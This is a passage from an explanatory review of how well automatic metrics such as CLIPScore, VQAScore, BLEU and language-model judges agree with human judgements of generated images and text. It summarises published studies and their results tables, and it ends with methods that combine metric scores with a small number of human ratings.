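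The wording of the rating scale has a large effect on how much raters agree. In a trial with 200 images, Otani and colleagues first had raters judge the match between image and text using general labels such as "matches somehow". Agreement was 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. It rose to 0.26 with more specific labels, such as "has several minor discrepancies". With fewer than about 100 texts, the ranking of the four image generators they compared could also change by chance.

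The rating method can even change which metric looks better. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected more than 100,000 ratings of images from four generators. They used four methods:

- a score from 1 to 5
- marking which words of the text the image fails to show
- answering yes-or-no questions about the image
- choosing the better of two images side by side.

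The researchers used about 1,000 prompts from existing collections and another 1,000 written to test particular skills, such as counting or rendering text. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with the scores from 1 to 5 and how often it matched people's side-by-side choices. TIFA, DSG and the researchers' own metric, Gecko, are question-based.

| Metric | Existing prompts, 1–5 scores | Existing prompts, side by side | New prompts, 1–5 scores | New prompts, side by side |
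|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.16 | 54.4% | 0.18 | 67.2% |
| TIFA | 0.34 | 41.7% | 0.32 | 53.2% |
| DSG | 0.47 | 49.6% | 0.45 | 58.1% |
| Gecko, using Gemini Flash | 0.58 | 72.2% | 0.59 | 78.8% |

TIFA and DSG appear much better than CLIP similarity when researchers collect only human scores, but the ranking reverses when they collect only side-by-side choices. Ties probably explain part of the reversal. A metric based on five yes-or-no questions can give only six different values, so it often can't separate two images, while CLIP similarities almost never tie. Comparing two images for the same text also cancels out any tendency of CLIP to give some texts higher similarities than others.

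The human ranking of the generators also depended on the rating method. On the existing prompts, people rated Google's Muse above its Imagen when they marked words, but preferred Imagen when they compared the two side by side. The other two methods showed no significant difference. Wiles and colleagues therefore used as their standard the result that most methods supported on prompts where raters agreed well. CLIP similarity was the only metric they tested that ranked any generators in the opposite order to this standard, and Gecko was the only one that detected every difference in it.

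Agreement can be lower still for specialised uses. In *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility*, Souayed, Ebling and Gao (2025) generated pictures to help people with intellectual disabilities understand simplified sentences. Four accessibility experts made 976 ratings, which included a score from 0 to 20 for how well the image matched the text. That score's Pearson correlation with CLIPScore was 0.13, or 0.17 after adjusting for how strictly each expert used the scale.

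The experts often disagreed with each other, which limits how high this correlation could be. Their agreement on how well the images matched the text, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.38 for images that all four had rated and 0.115 for images rated by at least two. As a rough guide, a perfect metric's correlation with one rater is the square root of the raters' agreement. Even at the lower level of agreement, a perfect metric would reach a correlation of 0.34, twice CLIPScore's.

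Before collecting these ratings, Souayed and colleagues used a formula based largely on CLIPScore to choose among five ways of instructing the image generator. The top two differed by only 0.001 in average CLIPScore. The later ratings give little reason to think experts would have made the same choice.

### Comparing images for the same text

The best evidence in favour of CLIPScore comes from *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024), which counts errors in images instead of asking people for ratings. Its benchmark, T2IScoreScore, has 165 texts and about 2,800 images, with between 4 and 76 images per text. If the text describes a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, an image without fruit has one error, an image with a blue shirt also has one, and an image with both errors has two. The test compares an image only with those that have the same errors and more,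 so nobody has to decide whether missing fruit is worse than the wrong shirt.

Saxon and colleagues measured ordering with the Spearman correlation between a metric's scores and the number of errors. They measured separation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two groups of images have the same distribution of scores and 1 when their scores don't overlap. ALIGNScore works like CLIPScore but uses a different pair of encoders.

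| Metric | Ordering, all images | Ordering, generators' natural errors | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| ALIGNScore | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| TIFA, using GPT-4V | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| DSG, using GPT-4V | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The third column covers images in which a generator made mistakes by accident, rather than images the researchers produced to contain particular errors. On these images, CLIPScore came within 0.04 of the best metric while using roughly a millionth of the computation. Saxon and colleagues argue that a metric needing so little computation is valuable where a system has to score images constantly, as in training or in monitoring a live service. The ordering statistic also penalises metrics for giving different scores to images with equal numbers of errors, so the table may slightly understate how well CLIPScore orders images.

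CLIPScore's lead in separation is less convincing. The separation statistic doesn't depend on which group scores higher, and it is high by chance when groups are small. Random scores would give an average separation of 0.57 with three images per group, and always 1 with one image per group. The benchmark averages only 3.4 images per group, and question-based metrics lose separation whenever two images tie. CLIPScore was also clearly worse than DSG at ordering the small set of real photographs (0.58 compared with 0.74).

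Even so, the ordering results agree with Gecko's side-by-side results. In both, the competing images came from the same text, and CLIPScore compared better with question-based metrics than when researchers compared scores across different texts. Counting errors is also not the same as measuring human preference, since one serious fault can spoil an image more than two trivial ones.

### Asking a model whether the image shows the text

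Lin, Pathak and colleagues, in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, proposed VQAScore, which uses a model that answers questions about images. For the text "the moon is over the cow", the question is whether the figure shows "the moon is over the cow", with an instruction to answer yes or no. The score is the probability that the model gives to the answer "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

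Using the probability of "Yes" gives a finer scale than using the answer alone. An image with a 90% chance of "Yes" scores above one with 60%, although the model would most likely answer "Yes" to both. VQAScore also doesn't need to split the text into separate questions, a step where other question-based metrics sometimes produce nonsense.

The table compares CLIPScore with VQAScore, computed using a model the researchers trained for the purpose, on five sets of human judgements. The first three rows give the chance that a randomly chosen image people accepted as a match scores higher than a randomly chosen one they rejected. The last two give the share of image pairs that the metric ordered as people did.

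| Human judgements | CLIPScore | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | 49.1% | 85.3% |
| EditBench | 60.6% | 77.0% |
| COCO-T2I | 63.7% | 85.0% |
| TIFA160 | 54.1% | 71.2% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 76.0% | 84.0% |

On DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult texts, CLIPScore did no better than guessing. It did best on Pick-a-Pic, where people chose between two images for the same text. That test had only 100 pairs, so VQAScore's 8-point lead over CLIPScore there could be due to chance, but the other differences are large.

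VQAScore also did better than CLIP similarity in independent comparisons. It correlated more strongly with human ratings than CLIPScore in all eight of Kasaei and colleagues' categories, and more strongly than any other metric in two. In Wiles and colleagues' study, a version that used Gemini Flash had correlations of 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 for CLIP similarity. But Kasaei and colleagues found that question-based metrics, including VQAScore, gave many images scores close to the maximum, which makes good images hard to tell apart.

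VQAScore can also change when the image doesn't visibly change. In June 2025, Zhang and Wan generated images for 1,000 COCO captions and added 1 to every colour value below the maximum of 255. People can't see the difference. For one image of a green hot rod sculpture, VQAScore fell from 43.85 to 33.49 out of 100.

| | VQAScore | CLIPScore | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in an image's score | 0.44 | 0.74 | 3.09 |
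| Largest change | 10.36 | 7.30 | 50.00 |
| Gap between the best and worst of four generators | 14.92 | 0.63 | 10.43 |

The change matters more for CLIPScore because its average change was larger than the gap between Stable Diffusion 3 and the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 (last row). Such changes mostly cancel out in a generator's average score, but anyone who uses these metrics to pick the best of several similar images may be choosing partly by differences that nobody can see.

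Zhang and Wan also generated the images three times with different random starting points. VQAScore ranked the four generators in the same order each time, but CLIPScore swapped the bottom two and DSG swapped the middle two. Zhang and Wan collected no human ratings, so they couldn't check whether VQAScore's consistent ranking was correct.

A higher average also doesn't mean that a generator usually makes the better image. In one of the three rounds, PixArt-Sigma had a significantly higher average VQAScore than Stable Diffusion XL (87.16 vs. 86.01). But PixArt-Sigma scored higher on only 49% of the captions, while Stable Diffusion XL scored higher on 50%.

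### CLIP similarity as evidence of better data

Researchers also use CLIP similarity as evidence that a dataset has improved. In *S1-MMAlign*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 15.5 million figures from scientific papers and had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, rewrite the captions. They gave the model each figure, the title and abstract of its paper, and the passage that discussed it. The average CLIP score rose by 18.21%, which they call a "substantial quality uplift". They report no human ratings of the captions, so we don't know whether people would find the new ones more accurate.

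The score could have risen simply because the new captions describe what is visible. One original caption describes the figure only as a rechargeable battery cell. The new caption describes the figure's seven panels and names the curves and axes in each. Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore favours literal description over information that the image doesn't show. A caption that correctly identifies a bar chart but gives the wrong height for a bar could easily score higher than a short, accurate original.

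Long captions are also a problem because standard CLIP models accept only 77 tokens (words or parts of words). The average caption grew from 267 to 759 characters, so with such a model, roughly the second half of a typical new caption would not affect the score, even if it contained mistakes.

The percentage also means little because CLIP similarity has no fixed zero for a bad match. A rise in average similarity from 0.25 to 0.295 would be an 18% increase. With a CLIP model whose similarities were all 0.2 higher, the same rise would be from 0.45 to 0.495, a 10% increase.

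Wang and colleagues have better evidence that the new captions are useful for training. They trained two vision-language models on one million of the figures, once with the original captions and once with the new ones. Both models did better with the new captions on all ten scientific benchmarks. One model's accuracy on questions about charts rose from 39.7% to 51.9%. But a model can learn from captions that contain some errors, and Wang and colleagues warn that the rewriting model may have invented details, especially in highly specialised fields. Experts in those fields would have to check a random sample of captions against the figures to find out how often it did.

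## When does CLIP similarity favour the wrong image?

CLIP similarity is most likely to favour the wrong image when two images show the same things in different arrangements. It is also unreliable when the images differ in the number of objects, in whether they include something the text rules out, or in a detail mentioned late in a long text. In these cases, the score mismeasures how well an image matches the text. Sometimes the score measures the match correctly, but people misread it as a measure of overall quality, even though an image can show everything the text describes and still be ugly or distorted.

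### Same words, different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models can match images to captions that differ only in word order. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model passes the image test if it gives the right image the higher score for each caption, and the caption test if it gives the right caption the higher score for each image.

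| | Image test | Caption test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| CLIP | 10.5% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The image test is closer to how researchers evaluate image generators, because it compares different images for one text. CLIP did much worse than guessing on it, which is what one would expect if word order hardly affects the score. Suppose the similarities are:

| | Image of plants around a lightbulb | Image of a lightbulb around plants |
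|---|---|---|
| "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other, so CLIP passes the caption test. But the first image scores higher than the second with both captions, perhaps because its lightbulb is easier to see, so CLIP fails the image test. Swapping the words changes the similarity by only 0.01, while switching images changes it by at least 0.04.

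When CLIP picks the same image for both captions, it is right for one of them. Its accuracy on single choices could therefore be as high as about 55% (10.5% plus half of the remaining 89.5%). Guessing would give 50%.

The result depended on what the swap changed. CLIP passed the image test on 8% of the examples that swapped objects and 9% of those that swapped relations, such as verbs or prepositions. It passed on 42% of a group of 26 examples whose captions tended to be very short, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". In many of these, the swap changes what the words mean, so a model can tell the captions apart without working out who does what to whom.

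CLIP failed every example whose two images came from the same photo series, with similar people, backgrounds and lighting. There were at most a few dozen of these, but they resemble a common use of the metric, choosing among similar images that one generator made from the same text.

Some of *Winoground*'s examples are hard for other reasons. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text. These difficulties can't explain most of CLIP's failures, since crowd workers passed the image test 88.5% of the time.

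Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) found a similar weakness in a much larger test, which they describe in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. A bag of words is a text treated as an unordered collection of words. The test has more than 50,000 cases in which a model has to choose the right caption for an image. In the relations test, the model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In the attributes test, it might choose between "the black jacket and the blue sky" and "the blue jacket and the black sky".

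CLIP scored the correct caption higher in 63% of the relations cases and 62% of the attributes cases, where guessing would give 50%. On spatial relations such as "below", its average accuracy was only 56%. These tests keep the image fixed and vary the caption, so they don't directly measure how often CLIP would score the wrong image higher. They may also overstate a model's ability, because it could reject a caption about grass eating a horse without using the image.

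### Why CLIP's training seldom requires word order

CLIP learns to pick an image's true caption out of a batch, and the other captions are usually about something else. Suppose an image of a horse eating grass has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.15 with each of 999 unrelated ones. With a scaling factor of 100, the true caption's probability is:

1 / (1 + 999 × e⁻¹⁵) = 99.97%

Training has almost nothing left to improve, even if the model can't distinguish who is eating whom. If the batch also contained "the grass is eating the horse", with a similarity of 0.299, the true caption's probability would drop to 52%. Learning word order would help much only with such pairs, which are rare in ordinary web data.

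Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions of two standard image collections, and most of the models they tested became only slightly worse at matching images with captions. The same was true when they cut the images into pieces and rearranged them. A model can therefore do well on standard matching tests without using word order or the layout of the image.

They then trained CLIP further on COCO photographs, adding captions with swapped words and images that resembled each other.

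| Test | Guessing | CLIP | CLIP after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO captions | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k captions | 20% | 59% | 91% |

The large gains support their explanation, but the added captions resembled the wrong answers in the tests, so some of the improvement may come from practice at this kind of question. The encoders may also hold more information than the similarity score uses. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) locates the problem in the comparison between image and text, rather than in either encoder. However, ordinary CLIP similarity gives an evaluator only the result of that comparison.

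### Numbers and negation

CLIP probably counts poorly for the same reason. A training batch rarely contains both "three dogs on a beach" and "four dogs on a beach", so CLIP can usually match an image to its caption without counting. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, CLIPScore matched human judgement least closely on the number of objects.

Negation is another problem, because the text names the thing that should be missing. For "a street with no cars", the word "cars" may raise the similarity of an image full of cars.

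Li, Lin and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation*, tested how well metrics choose among images for prompts that include such features. They had DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL make nine images for each of 800 prompts written by professional designers. Basic prompts involved only objects, scenes, attributes and relations, while advanced prompts also involved counting, negation, comparison or similar reasoning. Three annotators rated how well each image matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 5.

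The table gives the average human rating of the image that each method chose from the nine.

| Method of choosing | DALL-E 3, basic | DALL-E 3, advanced | Stable Diffusion XL, basic | Stable Diffusion XL, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.62 | 3.82 | 4.05 | 3.17 |
| Highest CLIPScore | 4.64 | 3.78 | 4.17 | 3.21 |
| Highest VQAScore | 4.71 | 4.12 | 4.32 | 3.44 |
| Highest human rating | 4.94 | 4.53 | 4.62 | 3.84 |

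For DALL-E 3 images on advanced prompts, choosing by CLIPScore gave a rating 0.04 lower than choosing at random, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing by VQAScore raised the rating by 0.30, so better images were available. The last row somewhat overstates what a perfect metric could achieve, because the same ratings were used both to choose the image and to score it.

CLIPScore helped most with basic prompts and the weaker generator. The images in these cases probably had more obvious faults, such as missing objects, which CLIP can detect without encoding how objects are arranged. This may also explain why CLIPScore did much better on Saxon and colleagues' benchmark, which compared images with different numbers of errors.

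Using CLIPScore to choose among DALL-E 3 images didn't give better results when there were more images to choose from. The average rating over all prompts was 4.13 with three images and 4.09 with nine, compared with 4.11 for random choice. With VQAScore, the rating rose from 4.23 with three images to 4.33 with nine.

The advanced prompts combine several skills, so these results don't show how much of the problem comes from counting or negation alone. Li and colleagues found that VQAScore also has trouble counting larger groups of objects, though it counts small ones reasonably well.

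### Words written inside the image

An image can also score highly because it contains the right words instead of the right object. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the class name most similar to it, so the label had made the image more similar to "iPod" than to the name of the fruit.

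Training on web data encourages this shortcut, because captions often repeat text visible in the image. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 103.8 million images with captions, includes a textbook diagram of a plant. Its original web caption is the line printed on the diagram, "A typical plant body contains three basic organs: roots, stems, and leaves". A model could match the caption to the image by recognising the printed words, without recognising a root or a leaf.

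For the prompt "a birthday party", an image generator might happen to produce an almost empty room with the words "birthday party" on a banner, and the banner could raise the image's CLIP similarity score. Someone using CLIP similarity to choose an image would need to check that the score hadn't come mainly from the banner. The apple experiment shows that such an error is possible, but not how often it changes the ranking of generated images.

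### Text beyond the limit

CLIP's 77-token limit also matters when someone generates an image from a long prompt. One caption in *MONET* describes a card showing the chemical element helium. Its first three sentences cover the card and a potted plant, and the fourth mentions a box of pencils and scissors. The cut-off falls near the start of the fourth sentence, so if someone used this caption as a prompt, CLIP would compare the image with a text that doesn't include the pencils or scissors. Omitting them from the image would not directly lower the score.

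Aubin and colleagues found signs of this problem when they compared original web captions and captions from four models. Annotators saw an image with two captions and chose the better one, or said that both or neither were good. The researchers turned these votes into scores using Elo, a chess rating system in which competitors gain points by winning.

People preferred the long captions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and InternVL3-8B to the original captions and the short ones written by Florence-2-Large. Three newer encoders, LongCLIP, SigLIP 2 and Jina-CLIP-v2, also scored the long captions higher. Standard CLIP's scores matched the human ranking poorly, which Aubin and colleagues attribute to its 77-token limit on text.

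The annotators had instructions to watch for invented details, especially in longer captions, so they weren't meant to reward length alone. But with only five sources, a metric that rewarded length might also have agreed fairly well with people. The encoders also differ in more than their text limits. To isolate the limit's effect, researchers would have to test one encoder with full and shortened versions of the same captions.

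The study also varied the captions while keeping the images fixed. A longer text limit lets more of a prompt influence the score, but CLIP still failed on *Winoground*'s captions, which were short enough for it to process in full.

### Detail that the text doesn't mention

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that CLIP similarity penalises an image for rich detail that its text doesn't mention. They start by dividing the information in an image v into what it shares with the text t and everything else:

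I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v | t)

Here I(v; t) is the mutual information, which measures how much the image and the text reveal about each other. I(v | t) is the information that the image adds, such as lighting, texture and background objects. They then describe CLIP similarity as:

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) × I(v))

For a fixed text, I(t) is constant. Adding image detail that the text doesn't mention increases I(v), which raises the denominator and lowers the score. If the total information in the image doubles, the shared information has to grow by 41% to keep the score the same.

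Suppose the text contains 10 units of information. A plain image shows 9 of them plus 7 others, for a total of 16. A detailed image shows all 10 plus 15 others, for a total of 25.

| | Shared with the text | Total in the image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain image | 9 | 16 | 9 / √(10 × 16) = 0.71 |
| Detailed image | 10 | 25 | 10 / √(10 × 25) = 0.63 |

According to the formula, the plain image scores higher even though it leaves out part of the text.

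The first equation splits a total into two parts. The second, an approximation that Ba and colleagues state without deriving, is the weak step in the argument. CLIP's vector for an image doesn't hold all the information in the image. Ba and colleagues themselves write that CLIP's encoders extract only the minimal information needed to match images with texts. If the image encoder discards the texture of a wall, adding texture can't lower the score.

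The effect is weaker in their own data than the formula suggests. For each prompt, they had three images: one people had rejected, one people had preferred, and a detailed one that a newer generator made from an expanded prompt. They ranked the detailed image highest because of how it was made. The table shows how often two metrics agreed with that ranking. PickScore is a version of CLIP trained further on human preferences.

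| Comparison | CLIP | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred image above rejected image | 64.3% | 74.8% |
| Detailed image above preferred image | 52.8% | 75.4% |
| Detailed image above rejected image | 63.8% | 86.9% |

CLIP scored the detailed image above the preferred one 52.8% of the time, so it barely favoured the detailed image. A consistent penalty for detail would have pushed that figure well below half. There might still be a penalty for some images, offset by a better match in others.

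A near-tie may also be correct for a metric of text-image match. If the prompt is "a cat on a chair" and both images show a cat on a chair, they match it equally well, but that doesn't mean people would like them equally.

### Steering a generator with CLIP

These weaknesses matter more when developers use CLIP similarity to control what a generator produces. *GLIDE* (2021), which introduced one of the generators Otani and colleagues compared, tested this use with human raters.

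GLIDE is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. CLIP guidance adjusts the image at each step to raise its CLIP similarity with the prompt. Classifier-free guidance instead exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt at each step, so it uses no outside score.

CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance. People then compared pairs of images generated from COCO captions, judging their realism and how well they matched the captions. The table gives the resulting Elo scores.

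| | Realism | Match with the caption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP guidance | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 82.7 | 110.9 |

On the usual Elo scale, these gaps mean that people would prefer the image made with classifier-free guidance about 71% of the time for realism and 62% of the time for caption match. The second result counts more against CLIP similarity, because the metric is meant to measure how well an image matches its caption, not how realistic it is, and it still favoured the method whose images matched less well.

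*GLIDE* suggests that CLIP guidance may have been finding adversarial examples, images altered in ways that raise a network's score without looking better to people. Zhang and Wan later found that invisible colour changes can shift CLIPScore, which makes this explanation plausible, but *GLIDE*'s human comparison doesn't identify the cause.

Using CLIP similarity as a training reward can change a generator permanently. When Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo this way, they labelled the result a "crash". The images' average aesthetic rating, as predicted by a network, fell from 6.29 to 5.18, and a measure of detail based on JPEG compression fell from 313 to 280. Both measures are automatic, so the experiment shows that training changed the images substantially, but it does not show how much worse people would have found them or whether they matched their prompts any better.

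Developers can also leave the generator unchanged and search for better starting noise. A diffusion model produces a different image from each sample of random noise, so a program can use best-of-N selection, as Li and colleagues did with nine images. It can also gradually adjust a single noise sample to raise the score.

Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *CARINOX*, show how both methods can fail. When they used ImageReward, a metric trained on human preferences, as the only target, the chosen images still had missing objects, such as a computer mouse or a blue phone, and wrong relations between objects. Their own method combines both kinds of search and adds up several metrics, limiting how far any one metric can change the noise in a single step.

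As with text metrics, combining image metrics helps only if they have different weaknesses. Two CLIP-based metrics could both give too high a score to an image that has the right objects in the wrong places.

### Repeated edits

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that human ratings can fall sharply while CLIPScore hardly changes or even rises. The study tested five image editors on scenes from China, India, Kenya, South Korea, Nigeria and the United States. Each editor applied the same instruction five times in a row, working each time on its previous output. One instruction was to change the image to represent a traditional house in Korea.

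Seventeen experts rated images from their own country on a scale of 1 to 5 for image quality and for how well the images represented the culture. The human quality score is the average of the two ratings. Over the five rounds, the mean CLIPScore rose from 3.0 to 3.2 on the study's scale, while the human quality score fell by 44.2% on average.

The paper's figures are inconsistent. Another of its tables has CLIPScore near 2, with an average rise of only 0.7%. The drops in human scores listed for each editor and country average about 41%. But in both versions, human scores fell steeply and CLIPScore rose slightly.

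CLIPScore and the human quality score had a correlation of 0.42, higher than in several of the studies in the previous section. But a correlation reflects all the differences between scores, including those between countries and between kinds of scene, so it can be positive even if the two averages move in opposite directions from one round of editing to the next. Someone who had checked only the correlation might have considered CLIPScore a reasonable guide.

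Much of the drop in human scores probably came from general visual damage. Aesthetic ratings predicted by a neural network had a correlation of 0.78 with the human quality score, and their average fell from between 4.0 and 4.4 to about 3.0. CLIP similarity isn't designed to measure this kind of damage, so a stable CLIPScore may have accurately reflected how well the images matched their text, but a user would be wrong to treat it as evidence that the images were still good.

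Cultural representation is harder to separate from how well the image matches the instruction, because the instruction named a country. A house that no Korean expert would recognise as traditional doesn't fully match a request for a traditional Korean house. The editors often added flags or changed the colours instead of correcting clothes, buildings and other details. A flag may be enough to raise CLIP similarity with a country's name, although the study didn't test this directly. The human quality score combines the two ratings, so it can't show how much of the fall came from a worse match and how much from worse-looking images.

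## What should an evaluation report instead of, or beside, these scores?

An evaluation should report human ratings of a random sample of outputs, which automatic scores can supplement when the number of ratings is limited. The evaluation should also state which quality each score is meant to measure and how closely the score matched human judgements on that task. Few published evaluations do all of this.

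### What researchers report now

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 text generation papers published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics, and 81.5% of the translation papers used BLEU. The share of translation papers that used BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, when 39% used COMET.

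Model judges spread much faster. They appeared in less than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while the share of papers with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers, about a third of those that used a model judge, checked it against people.

Many researchers already had the data for such a check. Across all years, 433 papers used both a model judge and human raters, and 179 of these didn't compare the two. About three quarters of those 179 had used both to measure at least one quality.

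It isn't clear that model judges are replacing human evaluation. After allowing for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with a model judge were 28% more likely to include human evaluation than papers without one. But this doesn't show what the researchers would have done if model judges hadn't existed. In question answering, human evaluation dropped sharply as model judges spread.

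Papers also rarely explain what a metric is for. Two annotators read 50 of the papers, which mentioned metrics 183 times. They agreed that the paper had named the quality being measured in only 21% of those cases. When papers did give a purpose for BLEU, they gave different ones, such as measuring coherence, relevance or how much content the output kept.

### Why BLEU and ROUGE persist

Researchers still report these scores partly because they can compare a new system's BLEU score with one from an old paper without obtaining the old system or paying people to rate its output. Post showed that this comparison works only if both papers used the same settings. Many older datasets also have only one reference per input, which makes an overlap score the easiest thing to calculate.

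Overlap scores also cost almost nothing and are deterministic, so the same program gives the same text the same score years later. A company may change or withdraw a model used as a judge, and Oliva and colleagues note that rewording the prompt can change a judge's scores even when the criterion stays the same.

These are good reasons to keep BLEU in results tables and to use it to catch faults during development, but they have no bearing on whether a higher score means a better system.

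### What the alternatives fix and what they add

Embedding metrics such as BERTScore allow for paraphrase, so they help with outputs like the correct leaflet translation that scored 0 on BLEU. They may not flag the dangerous translation, because, as Oliva and colleagues point out, two sentences with opposite meanings can have similar vectors if they differ only by a negating word. The scores also depend on which network produces the vectors. On the German law exams, scores from sentence embeddings matched the graders' marks much less closely than BLEU scores did.

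Metrics trained on human ratings can capture patterns that no simple formula does, such as which errors people consider serious. They also have the same limits as those ratings, such as covering only certain languages, kinds of text and systems. COMET-22, which was trained on ratings of older translations, ranked systems less accurately than BLEU at WMT in 2025.

When its training ratings fit the task, a learned metric can match human judgements more closely than much larger models do. Gehrmann used 7,793 summaries for which people had judged whether the article supported the summary. A metric trained on ratings of this kind had a correlation of 0.59 with the human judgements. Six set-ups that used language models as judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations between 0.42 and 0.50, though newer models may do better.

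Model judges don't need a reference or ratings to train on, and an evaluator can specify which quality to rate. The best ones ranked translation systems more accurately than BLEU in 2025 and 2026, and VQAScore applies a similar idea to images. But judges have known biases towards long answers, confident wording and polished style, and their choice between two answers can depend on which comes first. They may also favour familiar kinds of text, which can include their own output.

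The effect of answer order is the easiest to reduce. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave their judges each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Evaluators can also adjust for answer length, as one version of the AlpacaEval benchmark does, and can use a judge model from another developer so that no model judges its own output.

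Adding a second LLM judge protects against mistakes less than it seems to. In Gehrmann's test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time, although the human raters agreed only 73% of the time. The two models probably relied on similar features of the text, so they would tend to make the same mistakes.

Judges also agree with people less on specific qualities than on overall quality. Yang and colleagues had people extract the reported correlations from 70 papers. The typical correlation was fairly high for overall quality but around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence, with wide variation between papers. This may be partly because nearly all recent output is fluent, leaving few differences to detect. But Gehrmann cites two studies in which more detailed instructions hardly improved judges, which suggests that their scores depend on a built-in standard of quality. An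 evaluator who needs a coherence score should therefore check the judge against human ratings of coherence, even if it does well on overall quality.

### Combining a metric with a few human ratings

A biased metric can still make human evaluation cheaper. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used a statistical technique called control variates. People rate a random sample of outputs, and the metric scores every output. If the sample happens to contain outputs with unusually high metric scores, its average human rating is probably too high as well, so the method adjusts it downwards:

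estimate = (1/n) × Σ(yᵢ − α × gᵢ)

Here n is the number of rated outputs, yᵢ is the human rating of output i, and gᵢ is its metric score, rescaled so that the scores of all the outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. α is the covariance between the ratings and the rescaled scores, which is the number of rating points associated with a difference of one standard deviation in the metric.

Suppose a system has written 10,000 summaries and people rate 200 of them from 1 to 5. The ratings have a mean of 3.50, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with ROUGE, so α is 0.3. If the average ROUGE score of the 200 summaries is 0.1 standard deviations above that of the full set, the estimate is 3.50 − 0.3 × 0.1, or 3.47.

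The metric's errors don't bias this estimate. Over all outputs, g averages zero, so with random sampling the adjustment also averages zero, however bad the metric is. Calculating α from the same ratings adds a small bias, which shrinks quickly as the number of ratings grows.

The benefit is a smaller sampling error. If raters were perfectly consistent, the variance of the estimate would be 1 − r² times that of the plain average, where r is the correlation between metric and ratings. At r = 0.3, the factor is 0.91, so 200 ratings with the metric are as precise as 220 without it. At r = 0.8, the factor falls to 0.36, and 200 ratings are as precise as 556.

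Real raters disagree, and the metric can't remove that noise. Let γ be the variance between ratings of the same output, divided by the variance in quality between outputs. The variance without the metric is then proportional to 1 + γ, and the variance with it to 1 − r² + γ, which gives:

share of ratings saved = r² / (1 + γ)

| Correlation (r) | Saving with consistent raters (γ = 0) | Saving with noisy raters (γ = 1) |
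|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 32% |

In this formula, r is the correlation with the average of many ratings of each output. If an evaluator has instead measured the correlation with single ratings, noise has already lowered it, and the saving is the square of that correlation.

Chaganty and colleagues found that ratings of overall summary quality varied so much between raters (γ = 1.00) that even a perfect metric would have saved only half the ratings. The metrics of the time saved 7% to 13% of ratings on summaries and answers to questions. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same ratings and scores could guarantee a lower variance, so larger savings would have required a better metric or more consistent raters.

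One way to make raters more consistent is to have them correct each summary and then measure how much they changed it. This lowered γ to 0.36 but raised the cost per summary from $0.15 to about $0.40. By the formula, an evaluation without a metric would then need 32% fewer judgements for the same relative precision.

### A simpler way to use the scores

Evaluators can get most of the same benefit by choosing the sample carefully. With 1,000 outputs, for example, an evaluator can sort them by metric score, divide them into ten groups of 100, have people rate 20 random outputs from each group, and average the 200 ratings. If the groups differ in size, the evaluator weights each group's average by its share of the outputs. High-scoring outputs then can't be over-represented by chance, which leaves little imbalance to correct.

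Liu and colleagues tested this on three sets of human preferences between answers and on 19 question-answering systems. With this sampling, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main comparisons. They also tried rating more outputs from some groups than from others, which sometimes helped but could increase the error when the judge's confidence was high for outputs on which human ratings varied widely.

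### Comparing two systems

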